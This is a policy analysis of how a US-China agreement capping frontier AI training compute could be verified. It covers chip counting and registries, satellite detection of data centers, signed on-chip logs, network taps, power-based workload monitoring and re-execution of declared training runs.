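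How bad the trade-off is depends partly on what else inspectors would find at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material takes a long time and requires a few large plants. A state could make the bombs quickly at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to look into many secret places to be equally sure. A cap on AI resembles the production ban if only a gigawatt data center can break it, but seems closer to the bomb-making ban if a few racks can.

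AI is a hard case because the same chips serve so many purposes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to restrain military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. One data center might hold a company's most valuable weights, its customers' medical records and contract work for an intelligence agency. Managed access, a set of inspection rules that keep such secrets hidden, is meant to raise $\tau_{max}$.

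In the model, the watching state can miss violations but never gets a false alarm. This assumption is optimistic because inspectors would need extra access to tell false alarms from real violations, and that access could reveal more secrets.

### What changes with AI

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the faster a state can arm and the more it stands to gain, the more closely the other state must watch it. Violating an agreement is fairly slow if the state first has to build a data center. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site. But a state could start a prohibited training run immediately by diverting chips it already has.

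After finishing the run, the violator still has to test the model and put it to use in its armed forces, industry or laboratories to complete the breakout, and nobody knows how long that would take. If the larger model only writes somewhat better software, a hard-to-reverse advantage may take years or never arrive, but a few months might be enough if it greatly speeds up work on its own successor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead if it took that long to find and respond to a Chinese violation.

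Governments have less incentive to return to compliance when the violation involves model weights, because weights can be copied. The Soviets could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar while American satellites watched. A government that admits to training a forbidden model can delete it in front of inspectors, but the inspectors have no easy way to know whether another copy exists.

The earlier formula assumed that a violator caught in time gains nothing. Suppose instead that it keeps a share $s$ of the gain even after it is caught. Cheating then fails to pay only if

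$$qL > (1-q)G + qsG.$$

If the other party detects and answers violations 90% of the time, the agreement deters a violator that keeps nothing when caught as long as its loss $L$ is more than about a ninth of its gain $G$. If the violator keeps half the gain, $L$ has to be more than about 61% of $G$. If it keeps everything, $L$ has to exceed $G$ by more than about 11%, and even perfect detection deters only a violator that has more to lose than to gain. Catching a training run halfway through therefore deters violations far more effectively than proving afterwards that the run took place, because the violator keeps less of the gain.

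The advantage can also outlast the model. Engineers who have used a forbidden model to design a better chip or training method still know the design after they delete the model, and no commission could remove that knowledge.

An injured state with plenty of chips can respond to a violation by training its own model, so the violator gains only a head start that lasts roughly as long as detection and response take. The value of a three-month head start is perhaps the biggest unknown in deciding whether to comply. If AI progress stays steady, it may be worth some exports and a little prestige, but if each model helps build the next, the lead might grow before the other side can close it.

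### Shared danger or a race

All of this treats the forbidden model as a prize. If it is also a danger to the country that builds it, $G$ shrinks and may even become negative. Suppose a government values winning at 1 and the harm from losing control of the model at 20. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control, the run is worth

$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1,$$

and it will leave the run alone even if no inspector ever comes. At a 2% chance the run is worth $+0.58$, and the government is tempted. With these invented values the answer changes at about 5%, so two governments that read the same safety research a little differently could reach opposite decisions.

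Shared danger motivates compliance best when each government expects the other to hold back too. If the rival is going to train the model anyway, a government that holds back still faces the danger and also gives up the model's benefits. When both governments fear the danger, the purpose of verification is to reassure each that the other is holding back. That takes less intrusive monitoring than deterring a state that is eager to cheat.

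Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but add that governments know little about how to cause such changes deliberately.

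One reason to expect governments to race rather than hold back is that the danger and the reward need not fall on the same people. An AI model that is good at cyber attacks mainly threatens the other side, so fear of it does not restrain the side that builds it. Even when both sides share a danger, each government may trust its own engineers and worry only about its rival's. In a model by Stafford and colleagues that Hatz describes, investment in safety can also raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

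In the same model, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. If one state leads by five years, the other gains little from one secret training run, and the leader hardly needs one. With a gap of about seven months, both Washington and Beijing could believe that a single successful violation would decide the race.

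## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared data centers

A secret training run over the cap needs thousands of AI chips. A government can look for them by tracking chips from the factory onwards or by searching the other country for buildings that might hold them. Scher and Thiergart would do both but expect more from tracking the chips. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, while a secret data center may be hard to find, especially as developers learn to train one model across many separate sites.

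### Building a baseline

To establish a baseline, each state declares its data centers and the number and type of AI chips in each. Inspectors from the other state then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately because it requires access but no new technology.

Counting can confirm what a state has declared, but it can't show that the list is complete. For that, the other party needs a second total from somewhere else, and factory and sales records can provide one. The number of unexplained chips is

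$$U = \text{made} + \text{imported} - \text{exported} - \text{scrapped} - \text{declared}.$$

Suppose a state has made 1.5 million chips, imported 800,000, exported 100,000 and scrapped 50,000. It should hold 2.15 million. If it declares 2.06 million, 90,000 are unexplained. If the records are only accurate to within 5%, they could be off by more than 100,000 chips, so bookkeeping errors alone could explain the gap. But the gap may also be a violation, and a serious one, because 90,000 H100s running at peak rate would reach the placeholder cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP in about 65 days.

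The chip industry is unusually easy to audit because it depends on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. But most of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which would not be parties to a bilateral agreement, so the United States and China would need their help. China also makes more of its own chips than it used to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware through public sources, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's main source of AI computing power. American officials would therefore have to see the production records of Huawei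 and its suppliers.

A total shows how many chips are missing but not which ones. A registry solves this by giving each chip a serial number and recording its location, much as New START gave each missile an identification number. Inspectors can check a random sample of the serial numbers instead of reading them all. By the sampling formula used earlier for warheads, 300 random readings give a 95% chance of catching a site where one chip in a hundred doesn't match the registry. Serial numbers also stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites. The drawback is that a rival learns exactly how much hardware each company has and where it is kept.

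Tracking the custody of each chip keeps the registry up to date. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system that tracks every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, and normally forbids transfers to anyone outside the system. If the sender and the receiver both record each shipment, one that leaves the factory but never arrives shows up as a mismatch between their records. Thieves could still take chips in transit, which matters more if a violator needs only a few. A secret factory is a smaller concern for now, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

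#### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could also report its own location. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km, and servers in other places can narrow the area. A state can make a chip look further away by delaying its answer. It can't make the chip look closer unless it extracts the key and has another device answer from nearby, which is why Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem. They say the function could be built into new chips or into a second processor added to existing ones, but that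 either would probably need better protection against tampering.

The check reveals only a chip's general location, so companies may find it easier to accept than a visit. This imprecision is a weakness in a bilateral agreement. The delay can show that a chip has ended up on the wrong continent, but not that somebody has moved it from a declared data center to an undeclared one 50 km away, unless the other party is allowed to put a server very close to the site.

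The methods differ in how much access they need and in what is left if a state stops cooperating:

| Method | What the other party must be allowed to see | If cooperation stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations and site counts** | The list of sites, and the server halls themselves | The last list remains but goes out of date |
| **Factory and sales records** | Output, customers and shipments of chip makers | Records from other countries may still be available |
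| **Serial numbers** | The numbers on a random sample of chips | No new readings, though a chip found elsewhere is still identifiable |
| **Custody** | Every handover from factory to data center | Tracking ends at the state's border, but exporters can stop selling |
| **Signal delay** | Replies over a network, without entering the site | The chips fall silent, which the other party notices at once |

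A baseline quickly loses its value if it isn't updated. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a country's stock grew that fast, a year-old baseline would cover only a third of it.

### Chips that predate the agreement

Custody tracking works only for chips that leave the factory after it starts. The other party has to reconstruct where all the earlier chips went by using sales records that companies kept for their own accounting.

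*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures measure computing power in H100-equivalents rather than counting physical chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 because it can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The total covers chips sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, depending on how long installation takes. Several million were still between the chip maker and a working data center, so an inspector who visited only data centers would have missed them.

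Of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI did not trace to a named company, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom it treats as a single group. The other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and uses that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

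The Chinese figure matters most for a US-China agreement, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled into China in 2024. If all of them were as powerful as an H100, they would equal almost a tenth of the Chinese total. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to declare them, so an agreement might need to offer an amnesty for chips declared at the start.

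American totals are uncertain as well. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own TPU chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the 1.4 million gap between those figures is larger than China's entire known stock. Google presumably knows how many it has, so access to company books would remove much of this uncertainty. It would help less with chips that have changed hands several times, because a chip maker records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be assembling servers for someone else.

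Old chips also lack a built-in location check, and fitting millions of them with a second processor would take a long time. If custody covers every new chip, though, the number of untracked chips stops growing, and *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the parties then need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement begins. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, the old chips would make up about a ninth of it after two years. But 100,000 hidden chips can break the cap just as easily when they are a small share of the total.

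### Looking for buildings

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal its location. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had identified facilities housing 15% of the 20.2 million chips, but the two figures are from different dates. The 15% comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then.

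Coverage has since grown to 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 45% for early November, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. A small team using commercial satellite images and public documents has found perhaps half of the world's working AI compute. However, most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners were not trying to hide them. The remaining compute isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and often misses those under 100 megawatts.

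Its analysts recognise an AI data center by a combination of three features: cooling equipment, usually rows of boxes with fans on the roof or beside the building; a line of backup generators; and an electrical substation close by. In China a building often covers the substation, but the cables still come out of the building. Low-resolution images, which are free and frequent, are enough to spot newly cleared land, but analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less to count the fans.

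The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers use:

$$\text{computer power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}.$$

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI can check its estimates against other evidence, they range from 77% to 118% of the reference value. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, although a single building can hold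 tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses images to follow a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones. Only two of the zones later got enough cooling for AI. Epoch AI judged that the first building was running in June 2025, partly because coloured streaks in the image suggested that the fans were turning. By August 2026 it estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computer power. Huawei's construction began with an official ceremony, so the case doesn't test whether images can reveal a secret site. But the other party to an agreement would have had 20 months between the first land clearing and the first working building, long enough for a joint commission to meet several times.

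The Horinger figures also imply about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly twice what an H100 needs. A hidden cluster of Chinese chips would therefore be easier to find than one of American chips with the same computing power, at least until Chinese chips become more efficient.

#### Heat, electricity and paperwork

Infrared images can show whether a building is giving off heat, which helps tell a working data center from an empty shell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists them as a way to detect undeclared sites. Satellites can take these images without anyone's permission. Drones and aircraft can capture more detail, but the other state can keep them out of its airspace.

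Electricity records need more cooperation because the grid operator has to hand them over. A data center draws a steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Ansari adds that no published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the grid's records.

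Construction paperwork can reveal a lot where governments publish it. American data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the owner, address and number of planned buildings. A government that wanted to hide a site would be unlikely to publish such an application. Suppliers of chillers, generators and transformers also keep sales records, and suppliers outside the suspected country could share theirs without its consent. People who worked on the site may be better sources than any of these documents.

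### Why small sites disappear

A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. At the same rate, 100,000 use about 100 megawatts, or about 130 once cooling and other overheads add the 30% that Epoch AI considers typical. Nobody can easily explain away that much cooling equipment. As the site gets smaller, the equipment starts to look like what other buildings have:

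| H100s | Power for the servers | What analysts could see outside | Time to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP at peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling equipment on an industrial scale | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 16 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 160 years |

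The number of candidate sites also grows as the size threshold falls. A 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which *How to Catch a GPU* cites, puts the number of data centers of all kinds above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, with 70% confidence. This is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and those that companies run for themselves. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. A supermarket with a lot of refrigeration can use as much electricity as 100 H100s.

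*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that searchers can find most sites of 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. The evidence for this boundary is thin because it comes from one study, by Joshua Clymer, of a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* describes even a cluster of 100,000 H100s as difficult to hide but does not rule it out.

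For a single site, the blind spot below 10 megawatts is not very alarming at the placeholder cap, since 10,000 H100s would need at least 19 months to exceed it. The blind spot becomes alarming if the cap is lowered to keep pace with better algorithms. The strictest proposal compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. A hundred H100s, which fit in a 12-metre container, could exceed that limit in two months.

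A violator could also split a large training run across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that each might need perhaps only 5,000 chips. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as one site with 100,000, but each would use only about 5 megawatts. Splitting up the chips makes them harder to spot from space, but they would still be missing from the registry. The registry is less reliable for detecting a small theft, which could fall within its margin of error. Even a million missing chips could fall within that margin, but a million H100s at one site would need about a gigawatt and would be hard to miss from space.

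### The count-and-cap objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), reject this whole approach. They call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap verification logic" of arms control to AI. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, they argue, "with no inspectable change in inventory". In their view, states are competing over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and inspections and ceilings suit none of them. (A note adds that Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.)

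An agreement can count chips even though inspectors cannot count a model's capabilities and compute is only a rough proxy for them. Ansari gives the usual reasons for regulating compute: training needs equipment that uses a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and operations can be counted. Nuclear arms control made a similar compromise when SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but let each side improve its missiles.

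Dodge and Hochberg also weaken their own case by recommending strict export controls on chips, including those already sold, because such controls work only if governments can track the chips. They could answer that export controls, unlike declarations, do not rely on China's honesty. But they also give evidence that some chips get past the present controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips and were diverted from their stated destination. A chip registry would have to deal with the same kind of trade.

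The objection has more force against a cap on how many chips each state may own than against a cap on training. A state could stay within an ownership limit and still train a forbidden model, so inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips compute. Companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of owning them. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Epoch AI's total for China excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An agreement would have to specify whether each state's declaration includes rented chips. If it doesn't, a state could accurately declare all its chips at home and train the forbidden model in a third country, where neither party has the right to inspect.

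## Checking what declared chips were used to train

Take a declared data center with 20,000 AI chips, all of which inspectors have counted. Its owner reports that the chips spent 30 days training one model. If each chip did $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about a fifth of the peak rate behind the earlier H100 figures, the run used

$$20{,}000 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (2.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}) \approx 2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

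The declared run is far below the placeholder cap of $10^{27}$. The other party wants to know whether the run took place as described and whether the chips did anything else that month. Its inspectors can't tell by looking at the servers, and the company won't let a rival read its code. Researchers have proposed three ways to check. The chips could sign a log of their own work, devices on the network could record what the chips send each other, or sensors could measure the total work while inspectors repeat samples of the declared run.

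### Logs signed by the chip

Baker and colleagues outline an on-chip method that begins with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. When the host loads a job, it labels the job as training or inference and states where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software compares these labels with what the code does. The chip then signs a certificate with a secret key, and the host passes it on. The other party can check the signature at home and test the underlying log on equipment that keeps the log confidential.

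A host could delete the certificate for a forbidden run. To make this detectable, the chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, in storage that the host can't rewrite, so that a missing one would leave a gap. Each certificate could also state how many chip-hours it covers. A host that withheld one would then be unable to account for those chip-hours.

The labels are hard to check because a host can disguise data. It might send a forbidden model's weights out of the cluster encoded in what looks like ordinary output. It might also connect chips that lack the logging software to an otherwise compliant cluster, so each chip would have to check its neighbours' credentials before working with them.

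The host has the chips in its own building and can attack them for as long as it likes, which is a more basic problem. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies in 2024. In a US-China agreement, American inspectors would also have to trust chips from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the published design under a microscope, but a modern chip can have 100 layers. If they found a hardware flaw, the manufacturer usually couldn't repair it. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

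Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced chips that can run an agreed program on encrypted data, and developers have released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software. The H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed these counters for debugging and that anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Tamper-resistant counters exist only as designs, one of which would put 10,000 small security blocks on every chip, using less than 1% of its area.

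Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. This is the third of four ratings, which run from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. An agreement signed now therefore could not rely on on-chip metering for at least five years.

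### Recording the traffic

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. Engineers could copy this traffic by attaching network taps to existing servers. A tap is simple enough for both parties to examine.

Baker and colleagues sketch a procedure in which taps record random samples of everything that enters and leaves each server, including kernels, the small programs that tell the chips what to calculate. Analysts re-run some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the host claims, then compare the recorded traffic with the declared training code.

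This analysis would run on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties have inspected. The inspecting party would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The host would control everything that left the room, including signals sent by cable or radio and anything staff carried out, and might release only a "pass" or "fail". No such cluster exists yet for checking a treaty, and Scher and Thiergart call the necessary infrastructure "a tall order".

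Taps could also collect too much data to store. A connection between servers carries about 100 gigabytes a second. With eight chips to a server, the example data center has 2,500 servers, so taps on all of them could collect 250 terabytes every second and would have to discard nearly all of it. Chips inside the same server exchange even more data, but taps could reach those links only if manufacturers redesigned the hardware. If the traffic is encrypted, the host must also give the trusted cluster the keys.

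Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code. Taps fast enough for a full-speed network are also still an open problem, according to a recent blueprint for verifying frontier training described in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

#### Fingerprints at the edge

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid most of the storage problem by moving the tap to the edge of the data center. Their device hashes all the data going in or out, producing short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The inspecting party receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. Later the inspecting party picks some hashes at random, and the host must send the matching data to a trusted cluster. If the host misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such requests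 would expose at least one false record 96% of the time.

Neither party has to trust the other's electronics, because glass splitters send each side a copy of the light in the fibre. The host can confirm that only hashes go out, and the inspecting party can confirm that the host hasn't changed them.

The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. But a tap at the edge can't detect a forbidden training run inside the building. It only makes the results harder to get out, and some could still leak. For example, a host could hide information in the tiny variations that are normal in AI models' answers. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a host with a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. A host that used the forbidden model for research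 inside the same building would have much less to smuggle.

Another option is to restrict the traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast links inside each set and a very slow link to the outside. Each set could still answer users' questions in text, but the sets couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would look only at cables and switches. This could work at data centers that declare no large-scale training, but it would stop permitted training runs at the example site.

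### Adding up the work

In compute accounting, inspectors audit chip time by working out how much computation the chips could have done, subtracting the declared work they have checked, and asking about the rest. Most of the data come from analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric current or temperature. The readings stay in sealed devices until inspectors collect them.

Electricity meters can show that the example site's chips ran for 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, but not directly how many operations they performed. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the job and the code. Training programs also often recalculate a result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the model needs.

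One solution is to assume that the host ran its declared work efficiently:

$$\text{chip-hours explained} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{best useful operations per chip-hour}}.$$

At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, the declared run accounts for all 14.4 million chip-hours. But if the host's engineers have secretly reached $5 \times 10^{14}$, the run needs only 11.5 million chip-hours, leaving 2.9 million for about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of hidden work. Inspectors could assume the higher speed for everyone, but then an honest company with slower code would seem to have hidden a fifth of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such companies run their chips more efficiently, though this would have the political drawback of teaching a rival to train models better.

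#### What a 5% error could hide

Even if inspectors knew the right speed, their measurements would have some error. At the example site, a 5% error could hide about $10^{24}$ FLOP a month. That is a thousandth of the cap, which is too little to matter at a single site of this size.

The problem is more serious across a whole country. If a state has declared ten million such chips, five per cent of them (500,000) could reach the cap in about 58 days. The violator would have to take a little time from every data center and train one model across all of them.

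Independent errors partly cancel out. If the country has 100 equal sites and each measurement is off by about 5% in a random direction, the error in the total is about $5\% / \sqrt{100} = 0.5\%$. That corresponds to 50,000 chips, which would need 19 months to reach the cap. A mistake that affects every site in the same way, such as a wrong assumption about the best possible speed, doesn't cancel out. Inspectors would therefore gain more from testing how fast the chips can train than from buying more precise meters.

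#### Recognising work by its current

Sensors can also show what kind of work a chip is doing, because different programs draw current in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this by clamping a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recording more than 23 hours of work. He then trained a detector only on permitted activity (answering prompts and sitting idle) and had it flag anything that looked different.

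On the test day, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is impressive for one chip running a small model, but at the same rate, 20,000 chips with a sensor each would set off about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, because only about half an hour of the test was permitted inference and the rest was idle time.

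The detector was easy to sabotage. It had to be calibrated on a recording of permitted work, and mixing about a minute and a half of training into half an hour of calibration data made it miss one of the hidden runs. It gave no warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the calibration and periodically run known training jobs to check that the detector still detected them.

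When training made up 7% of the recordings used to set the detector's baseline for normal activity, the detector stopped flagging a full training run that was not in those recordings. Under a training cap, a data center that trains permitted models would need to include training in its baseline, so the detector would probably miss a forbidden run too. The method therefore looks most useful at sites that declare no training.

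Other researchers teach a program to tell training from inference using examples of both. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using measurements of electrical current, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% using the chips' own performance data. Both teams also tried to fool their programs. When light fine-tuning was disguised in one particular way, detection fell to between 48 and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp and to 43% for Rahman and Tajdari, although Gargiulo and Kulp had another test that brought their rate back to at least 98%.

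Physical sensors are the technical method closest to deployment. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable now for detecting large-scale activity, and in the near term for identifying AI work when inspectors combine it with other signals. No one has shown that power monitoring can measure the number of operations a frontier cluster performs to within 5%.

### Repeating samples of the run

Compute accounting works only if the declared run happened. Otherwise, a host could train a forbidden model and attribute the chip time to a permitted run that never took place. Inspectors can test the declaration by re-execution, repeating parts of the declared computation to see whether they give the declared results.

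Jia and colleagues proposed a version called proof-of-learning in 2021. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and records which data was used between them. A verifier later picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first and checks whether the result matches the second.

The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the training run. For a run at the cap, 0.01% of the work is $10^{23}$ FLOP, which a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do in about three days. If the verifier divides that work among 100 equal stretches of the run, chosen at random, and 5% of the record is false, the chance of catching at least one false stretch is over 99%. The chance falls to 63% if only 1% is false.

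Two computers rarely get exactly the same weights from the same training run, because hardware adds numbers in slightly different orders and rounds them differently. *OVIG* (2026) points out that this makes exact replay hard in training systems built for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier first compares hashes to make sure that nobody has altered the saved records, then repeats the calculation and accepts small numerical differences. Baker and colleagues note that in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

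#### Forged records

A successful replay shows that the declared data and code produce the declared result, but not that the developer actually produced it that way. Later researchers found several ways to exploit this. In one, the violator joins the records of two different runs, so every stretch replays correctly except the one at the join. If the record has 10,000 stretches and inspectors repeat 100, they have a 1% chance of finding it. They need a test that takes little enough compute to run on the whole record, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

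Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, in which the developer must show that a model came from the declared data. Under their protocol, the starting weights and the order of the data must come from random numbers that the developer could not have chosen. This prevents any forgery that depends on a carefully planned data order. Models also tend to memorise data they have just seen, so inspectors can test each checkpoint for signs of this.

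These defences have had only limited testing. Random ordering also doesn't suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns, because those data can't be shuffled in advance. This includes many kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

The code may be dishonest too. A "training" program could read finished weights from a file of supposed training data and copy them into place. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run the host's code inside a fixed frame that allows only updates of the form

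$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \ldots, g_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the weights after step $i$, each $g$ is a gradient (the direction in which the weights should change to reduce the model's errors), and $u$ is a short, simple rule. The program then can't overwrite the weights outright. A host might still exaggerate how much work it had done, for example by declaring the same run twice under different names, so inspectors would have to look for near-duplicates.

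In theory, a host could avoid re-execution by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing anything else about it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* says that proving every step of training would take too much computation.

#### Whose chips to use

If the host trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors could use Huawei chips in their trusted cluster, but those might contain a hidden function that falsifies the test. Alternatively, they could convert the code to run on American chips and accept larger numerical differences. Using software on one chip to imitate another exactly avoids both problems, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times the original computation.

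Researchers have tried re-execution in experiments, but the full procedure, with hostile hosts and a trusted cluster, is still a proposal. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, only three of which include re-running declared work, and Aaron Scher worked on two of those three.

Kimpson cites a study he wrote with Baker and Graham, which found that power readings put a much tighter limit on how much computation could be hidden when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

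### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even exact accounting can't stop a fixed cap from weakening as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every $h$ months, a model that takes $C_0$ operations today will, after $t$ months, take

$$C = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

The pace makes an enormous difference. The halving times below are illustrations, not measurements. The last column uses the 500,000 chips that a 5% error could hide in a country with ten million:

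| Compute halves every | Compute needed in three years for what takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today | Time for 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ | 20 days |
| 12 months | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ | 7 days |
| 6 months | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 22 hours |

In the last case, the example data center could do the work in less than its declared month without breaking the rules. To keep the same ability out of reach, the parties would have to lower the cap by a factor of 3 to 64.

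Companies would ask their governments to raise the cap as training runs grew, just when better algorithms had made a case for lowering it. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At this pace, the largest runs would go from $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025 to $10^{27}$ about 20 months later. Ansari also cites a similar recommendation for the European Union, whose AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models above $10^{25}$ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend raising that threshold to $10^{26}$ and reviewing it regularly.

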